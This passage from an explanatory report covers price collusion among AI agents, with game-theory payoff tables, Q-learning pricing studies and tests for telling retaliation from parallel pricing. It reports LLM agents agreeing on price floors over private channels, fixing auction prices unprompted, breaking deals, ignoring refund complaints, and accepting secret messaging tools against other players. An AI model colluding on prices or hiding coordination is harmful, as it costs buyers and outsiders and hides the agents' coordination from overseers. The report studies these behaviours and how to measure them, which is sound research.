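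Agents honoured the request more often when the ordering system blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. Among previously failed Opus 5 runs, 73 per cent succeeded on a second attempt with this rule, compared with 46 per cent without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. Letting only one lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

For the computing budget, however, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised the Claude teams' scores at every team size, whether the lead had sole control over the jobs or could only give advice. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight even outscored the coordinator. The commentary on Anthropic's experiments argues that an agent without real authority is a leader in name only, citing a test in which appointing one agent as chief executive did little to help a group build a game. The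 advisory leads are evidence against that as a general rule, at least when the other agents are willing to listen, which agents already trying to lock each other out might not be.

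## Price collusion between reciprocating agents

When sellers cooperate, their customers stand to lose, whereas in most of the games so far, cooperation put nobody outside the game at risk. Two sellers that trust each other, retaliate against price cuts and forgive quickly can profit greatly by charging their customers more.

### Pricing as a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 a unit. Buyers take 10 × (30 − price) units a day, so 100 units at a price of 20 and 150 at a price of 15. They all buy from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. The table gives each seller's daily profit, with the row seller's first:

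| | Rival charges 20 | Rival charges 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 20** | 500, 500 | 0, 750 |
| **Charge 15** | 750, 0 | 375, 375 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 750, R = 500, P = 375 and S = 0. Charging 20 is cooperation, undercutting is defection, and copying the rival's last price is tit for tat. By the conditions derived earlier, holding the price at 20 is a best reply to tit for tat when δ, the chance of another round, is at least 2/3. For sellers that reset prices daily and expect to stay in business, δ is far above 2/3.

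The table leaves out the buyers. The buyer willing to pay the most would pay 30 for a unit, and the last one to buy would pay no more than the going price. So at a price of 20, buyers gain an average of 5 on each of 100 units, or 500 in total. At 15, they gain an average of 7.5 on each of 150 units, or 1,125. Cooperation between the sellers therefore earns them a combined 250 more a day and costs the buyers 625.

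Real sellers can choose any price, which makes it harder to sustain collusion by matching alone. A seller that drops to 19.99 takes nearly the whole market for a day and earns almost 1,000. If its rival matches the new price from the next day on, each then earns almost 500 a day, so the cut was profitable. Matching deters small cuts only if it happens almost at once. A slower rival has to start a price war by responding with a much larger cut.

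### Agents that agree on prices

Anthropic's August 2026 research included a pricing game with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In round one, an agent pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round three they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

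Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence for it is weaker. Sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same price when they compete hard, though that price is low. Anthropic does not report the prices, so readers can't tell from the matching alone how much the buyers lost, if anything.

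An experiment posted on LessWrong, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, put three buyers and three sellers in an eight-round sealed-bid auction. The price of each trade was the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The agents had instructions to maximise their profit and could message anyone, but the prompt did not suggest topics. Sellers running models from every major developer proposed minimum prices to each other. Some also took turns getting the best trade, with one seller asking slightly more in one round in return for the same favour in the next. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent wrote that the sellers had pushed prices from 66 to 83.

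OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored the agents' conduct for illegality. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. These percentages are rough, because no other judge checked the scores and o3 was itself one of the thirteen models tested. It also gave scores of 9 or 10 to sellers that privately agreed on a price with a buyer, which may break the rules of a sealed-bid auction but is ordinary bargaining elsewhere. The prompt may have indirectly encouraged collusion by telling each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks. The experiment was small and its models are now old, but the messages leave little doubt that sellers tried to fix prices without being asked to.

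Agents do not always keep such agreements. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it too broke agreements with rivals. Each agent had instructions to make more money than the others, a goal that also made models defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Here defection probably helped customers by lowering prices, but Opus 5 also ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

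### Whether models accept secret tools

A private channel makes collusion much easier, so it matters whether an agent will accept one. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered models a secret message channel and a supply of secret strategic hints, each of which they could share with one other player. The standard offer included an explicit statement that the tool was unfair to the other players, but ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused.

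A neutral version of the offer still said that the other players did not know about the tool, but it dropped the word "unfair" and all talk of fighting or eliminating them. The table shows how often the two refusers and four newer models accepted each version:

| | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
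| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Wording other than "unfair" also affected acceptance. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that word but kept the language about fighting the other players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused both tools, while Qwen accepted the hints 86 per cent of the time. Listing ethical concerns in the offer cut acceptance among the larger of the original twelve models to between 0 and 16 per cent.

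Accepting the neutral offer is not clearly wrong, since private messages have many honest uses and the game's rules did not forbid them. But someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair, so refusals of the standard offer are weak evidence of what an agent would do in practice.

Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open models play Liar's Bar, a card game in which players lay cards face down, say what they are, and risk elimination if the next player challenges a bluff. Pairs with a secret channel mostly agreed not to challenge each other. Their rate of challenges fell from 98 to 31 per cent, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points a game. In a second game, about harvesting apples, the scores of players outside the alliance almost stopped growing. As in price collusion, two agents did each other favours and much of the harm fell on the others, though neither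 game involved prices.

### Counting the people outside the game

Any test that scores only the players will count a cartel as a success. In the example above, two sellers that always charge 20 have a cooperation rate of 100 per cent and the highest possible joint profit, 1,000 a day. If both charge 15, their cooperation rate is zero and their joint profit is 750. But when buyers are included, the total gain is higher at the lower price, at 1,875 a day compared with 1,500.

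Several of the experiments described earlier deliberately hid this difference by giving the moves neutral names. A model's cooperation rate in those experiments therefore can't show whether it would work reliably with colleagues or collude with competitors. Training models to score well on such tests might make collusion more likely.

One remedy is to run the same game twice with identical payoffs for the players. In the first version, nobody else is affected. In the second, the players read in the prompt that a group of customers loses more from each round of mutual cooperation than the players gain. An agent that takes outsiders into account should cooperate in the first version and compete in the second. The evaluation should report the outsiders' payoff next to the players'.

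### Learning algorithms that punished price cuts

Economists worried about price collusion between algorithms well before language models could run a shop. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied pricing algorithms that use a simple method called Q-learning. Each algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices in the last round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table with the result. The algorithms could not communicate and started with no information about the market.

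After hundreds of thousands of rounds, two such algorithms typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over competing sellers. In a representative setting, the figure was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. People in laboratory markets rarely manage to collude without communicating when there are more than two or three sellers, although some later experiments found that larger groups can.

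Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices up by forcing one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both then returned to the old price, usually within five to seven rounds. The algorithm forced to cut ended up worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases. At a typical price of 1.78, the rival responded with a cut of about 13 per cent whether the first cut was large or small, so it punished even small cuts, which matching alone would not deter. Prices also fell close to the competitive level when the algorithms put little weight on future profits, as expected if the threat of retaliation was keeping prices up.

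Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. A one-round price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But three further tests make it doubtful that the algorithms had learned anything like reciprocity:

- When one algorithm had to *raise* its price, the other usually cut its own, just as it did after a price cut. Tit for tat would have matched the rise.
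- When algorithms from different pairs met without any further learning, prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way between the competitive price and the monopoly price.
- When an algorithm faced grim trigger, it undercut within four rounds 77 per cent of the time.

They also calculated the most profitable way to deviate from each pair's usual prices, sometimes over many rounds, and found that doing so would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. On their account, prices stayed high because the algorithms had stopped experimenting and never discovered this. Calvano and colleagues had found that in about half of their sessions neither algorithm could gain by changing its strategy, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one pair of 1,024. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, because the possible gain shrank to 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained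 more like those of Calvano and colleagues. Punishment made a brief price cut unprofitable in both studies, but it may not have been enough to stop a rival that could find the most profitable deviation.

### Telling reciprocity from parallel pricing

Sellers can charge the same high price without reciprocating. They may use the same rule, such as charging twice their costs, or misjudge demand in the same way, which is especially likely if they are copies of one model. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning algorithms can get stuck at high prices without any punishment.

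*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests whether a seller is enforcing a high price by copying a running market, forcing the seller's rival in the copy to cut its price for a round, and comparing the seller's next moves with those in the original. Even without collusion, a seller in this market that cared only about its current profit would match 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's price cut. A response is therefore evidence of enforcement only if it is stronger than that and also makes the rival's cut unprofitable.

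They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, each against one of two fixed rivals, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. One rival played tit for tat. The other often undercut the agent and stopped only if it faced a price war. The last column below gives the gain or loss as a multiple of one round's competitive profit.

| Agent trained against | Price | Profit, compared with competing | Response to a 10% cut | Result for the seller that cuts |
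|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | Twice the cost | 1.50 times | None | Gains 0.39 |
| **A rival that undercuts** | Twice the cost | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | Loses 0.18 |

Buyers would see no difference between these two markets. In the first, each agent had learned to avoid provoking retaliation but not to retaliate, so a seller could cut its price without being punished. In the second, the agents had learned to play tit for tat, but this result was fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

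Among nine language-model setups that had no such training, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It matched the cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. The models' written reasoning predicted their behaviour poorly. Some open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but never retaliated.

The same test would show whether Anthropic's agents were reciprocating when they used the listings board. Researchers could make one agent lower its price for a few rounds and, in a separate copy, raise it. Reciprocating agents, unlike agents that merely reason alike, should follow the change in both directions by more than their current profit would justify.

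Buyers pay the same whether sellers keep prices high by retaliating against cuts or by all following the same markup rule. The difference matters more for the law, because competition law generally requires an agreement, and *Learning to Charge More* notes that high prices reached without communication are generally lawful. It could also affect the remedy. If retaliation keeps prices high, hiding or delaying information about rivals' prices should make it safer for a seller to cut its own, but this would do little about sellers that share a markup rule.

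In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only summaries of their own past profits, and revised their prices only periodically, drifted towards the competitive price. But the two designs differed in several ways, so the difference in information alone may not explain the result. When sellers of different designs competed, one sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both could still charge more than their costs.
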